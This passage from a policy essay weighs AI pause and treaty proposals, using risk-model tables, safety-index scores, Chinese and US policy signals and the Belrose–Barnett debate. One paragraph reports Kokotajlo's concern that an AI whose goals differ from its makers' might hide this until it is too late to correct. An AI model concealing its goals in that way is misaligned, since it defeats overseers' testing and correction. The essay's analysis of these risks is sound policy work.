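Both figures are inputs to Gan's model, not findings. In the model, an AI system already in use carries some danger every month, and each step to a stronger system adds more. Safety research reduces both dangers. A year of it at the usual pace cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds.

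Gan then adds a rival that keeps racing whatever the leader does:

| What the leader does | Global risk if the danger ends when one country finishes | Global risk if each country must finish safely |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
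| Pauses for 12 months and moves all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Obeys a monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

Two of these rules, the ceiling and the rule about older models, raise global risk when the model includes a racing rival. They slow the leader late, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower gets close and the world faces two highly capable, poorly controlled systems at once. Without the rival in the model, the ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68 per cent.

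The two columns differ so much because the first is based on the assumption that the winner makes the world safe from the other country's AI, perhaps through what Gan calls a defensive intervention. The winner might have to shut down its rival's project by force, so some of the safety in that column may depend on one country dominating the other.

If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk in the first column is 27 per cent, hardly better than when the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps because the pause can last longer without anyone overtaking. A two-year pause lowers the risk to 7 per cent, and a three-year pause lowers it to 2.3 per cent. But if each country must finish safely, the two-year pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent, because the follower later goes through the dangerous period with weaker safety research.

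Sharing that research would therefore lower the risk greatly. When the leader pauses alone and each country must finish safely, the risk falls from 94 to 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety at the leader's normal rate. It falls to 47 per cent if the follower keeps its slower programme and also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

The choice of R matters too, because an unrestrained race is not the only alternative to a global regime. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even under Plan A. Take that as H, and suppose a broken agreement is as dangerous as the 75 per cent race. Compared with that race, any chance of success makes the agreement worthwhile. Compared with national safety rules that bring the risk down to 40 per cent, the agreement is worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below 25/60, or 42 per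 cent. (If Kokotajlo's 15 per cent already allows for the deal breaking down, the agreement does better than this.)

### When a delay does most good

The AI Futures Project would put most of the delay late in the process, because the danger is greatest then and smarter AI can do more useful safety research each month. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger in a full-speed race comes in its last three months.

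But a late pause also leaves a more dangerous system running while researchers work. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds the monthly dangers together into a cumulative hazard, h, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−h). Suppose h is 1.0 without a pause, a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe, with 0.4 of it arising early and 0.6 late. A six-month pause adds 0.01 if it comes at the start and 0.15 if it comes just before the late stage. With these invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe is:

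| Assumption | Early pause | Late pause |
|---|---|---|
| Research during the pause halves all later danger | 40% | 57% |
| Early research removes 20% of later danger, late research 80% | 56% | 49% |
| As in the row above, but a racing rival adds 0.2 during the late pause | 56% | 58% |

The late pause is better only if late research is much more productive and no rival is racing. An agreement that also slows the rival can make a late pause worthwhile when it would be a mistake for one country alone. The best time to pause also depends on the speed of development. Gan finds that a lone leader should pause at the start if a full-speed race takes 18 months. If the race takes 36 months, the best pause begins nearly 15 months in, although the remaining risk is then 49 per cent instead of 29.

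A rival also limits how long safety research can take. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the leader has at most 30 months, because full-speed development takes 18 months and the rival needs another 12 to catch up. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take at least 17 months even with every chip devoted to safety. If their work is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

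Gan finds that a lab can come close to this limit by doing safety research first and then repeating its original development path. Because its compute quadruples every year, a lab that starts a year late can repeat the path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In the version that works with the least productive safety research, the risk is 8 per cent. That figure excludes any danger from the rival's own AI, because the rival's only role in this model is to set a deadline.

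### Whether the likely cheats are less careful

Published safety practices give some support to the fear that Chinese developers take less care. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, and the "existential safety" grade covers plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI:

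| Company | Home country | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
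| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

The American companies' scores average 1.8 and the Chinese companies' average 0.7, but xAI, an American company, scores below two of the three Chinese ones. Anthropic says that none of 13 leading Chinese labs had disclosed tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also cites an independent assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests for help with such weapons far more often than leading American models did.

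The Future of Life Institute's index rewards companies for publishing, which overlaps only partly with being careful. The institute relies mainly on public information and cannot check the companies' claims or how well they guard their model weights. None of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework, and they rely largely on government rules. The institute also campaigns, and it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause.

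A company's score is also weak evidence about a secret government project, which would be the most dangerous kind of cheat. Its staff could not ask outside experts to test their work, and they might hurry for fear of exposure.

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause alone if their models approach dangerous thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic warns that a close race with China would push companies on both sides to release models without proper testing, and concludes that the United States should build a larger lead. A supporter of a global regime can use the same evidence to argue that careful companies will become less careful if the race continues.

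Chinese officials have begun to discuss the danger more directly. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says Xi called in July for international cooperation through a new World AI Cooperation Organization. In the same speech, Xi referred explicitly to "loss of control". DigiChina's *Forum* describes this as new, since "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Two months earlier, Xi and Trump had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists loss of control among the dangers neither country can handle alone. One of the researchers suggests that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers".

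China's AI policy has changed less than the speeches about it. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that in September 2026 the country's AI regulator brought up the danger of losing control of AI. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a state-backed testing body extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026. But the revised Cybersecurity Law's new clause on AI created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that advanced AI could escape control, but gives the problem medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon.

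That last view is the most worrying for a regime, because inspectors find it hardest to deter a government that thinks its own project is safe. Trump has also played down the danger, so the same worry applies to the US government. The evidence supports a higher K for a careless cheat but does not establish that the cheat would be Chinese.

### What Belrose and Barnett predicted

Many of these worries came up in a September 2023 debate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse.

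Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that safety researchers make progress by trying their methods on the newest models, so a pause would deprive them of the evidence they need most. Belrose also expected a realistic pause to leave some countries out. The least cautious researchers would move there or work remotely for foreign labs, and illegal labs would take less care than legal ones. Chips would become cheaper during the pause, making it harder to enforce and AI progress more sudden once it ended. Countries inside the pause might be tempted to go to war with those outside.

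Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote MIRI's *The Closing Window*) was more worried about a pause that worked. He argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a ban intended to be short could become permanent. He thought enforcing it as computing became cheaper would probably take a world government, or something close to one, with intrusive powers. People would also lose the benefits of advanced AI, including medical progress, while the ban lasted.

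Later proposals answer some of these points well. Plan A and MIRI's draft both cover the United States and China, control chips and put pressure on holdouts, so a careless researcher would find it harder to move the work abroad than under a national slowdown. The hardwired pause would stop most training chips from accumulating, while Plan A relies on the threat to destroy new data centres if the deal fails.

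Plan A also gives the fullest answer to Belrose's point about feedback, because researchers would spend the pause studying AI as capable as the best human experts, rather than the weaker systems they would have if development halted at today's level. In Gan's model, the risk is 71 per cent if all compute goes to customers during the pause and 29 per cent if research compute goes to safety, so what researchers do with the time matters more than the pause itself. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo offers a different reply, which is that an AI that knew its goals differed from its makers' might hide this until it was too late to correct, and ordinary testing would then give false reassurance. If so, faster development would bring more feedback without revealing the most important failures.

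Barnett's argument remains strong against a halt lasting decades, and even Plan A's pause could continue indefinitely. Plan A would limit the other harm Barnett describes, because people would have expert-level AI throughout the pause. It would also avoid a single world regulator, since each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. But neither Plan A nor MIRI's draft has a convincing way to keep the decision to lift the pause from becoming a political fight.

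### Losing control or being dominated

A single figure for catastrophe combines two different harms. People might lose control of AI altogether, or one state might keep control of it and use it to dominate everyone else. The original example could divide like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Loss of control | Domination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Regime holds | 3% | 2% | 5% |
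| Regime broken | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Breaking the regime restores the original danger of losing control and greatly increases the danger of domination. How reliable the regime has to be therefore depends on how bad someone thinks each outcome is:

| How bad domination is compared with loss of control | Regime is worthwhile if its chance of failure is below |
|---|---|
| A tenth as bad | 87% |
| Half as bad | 60% |
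| Equally bad | 44% |
| Twice as bad | 32% |
| Only domination matters | 11% |

People who fear extinction above all can accept a regime that would probably fail, because failure would leave them little worse off than a race. People who regard permanent rule by a hostile state as the worst outcome need a regime that is almost certain to work. Two readers can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the regime. Domination arguably deserves less weight than extinction because people would survive it and might eventually free themselves. But advanced AI could make a dictatorship much harder to overthrow than any in the past.

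The weighting also changes which kind of cheat is worse. Suppose a careful cheat reduces the risk of losing control under a broken regime to 5 per cent, but the risk of domination is 45 per cent, so K is still 50 per cent. Someone who thinks domination is a tenth as bad as losing control should now prefer even a broken regime to the race. For someone who thinks domination is twice as bad, the threshold falls from 32 to 26 per cent, so a more careful cheat makes the treaty less attractive to them.

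The estimate of a 5 per cent risk of domination in a race may be too low, because it is based on the assumption that the careful side usually wins and then behaves well. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so China might get superhuman AI soon after the United States built it. Kokotajlo also sees a very real chance that superintelligence would end American democracy. If the true risk of domination in a race is 15 per cent, the reader who considers domination twice as bad as losing control should accept a regime with up to a 59 per cent chance of failure, up from 32 per cent.

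Governments are unlikely to agree on how harmful it would be for one country to win the AI race and dominate the others. An official in Washington may see no loss in an American victory, while one in Beijing would see it as the domination China wants to avoid. Because the United States leads, the race looks more threatening to China, which could rationally accept a less reliable agreement than the United States would.
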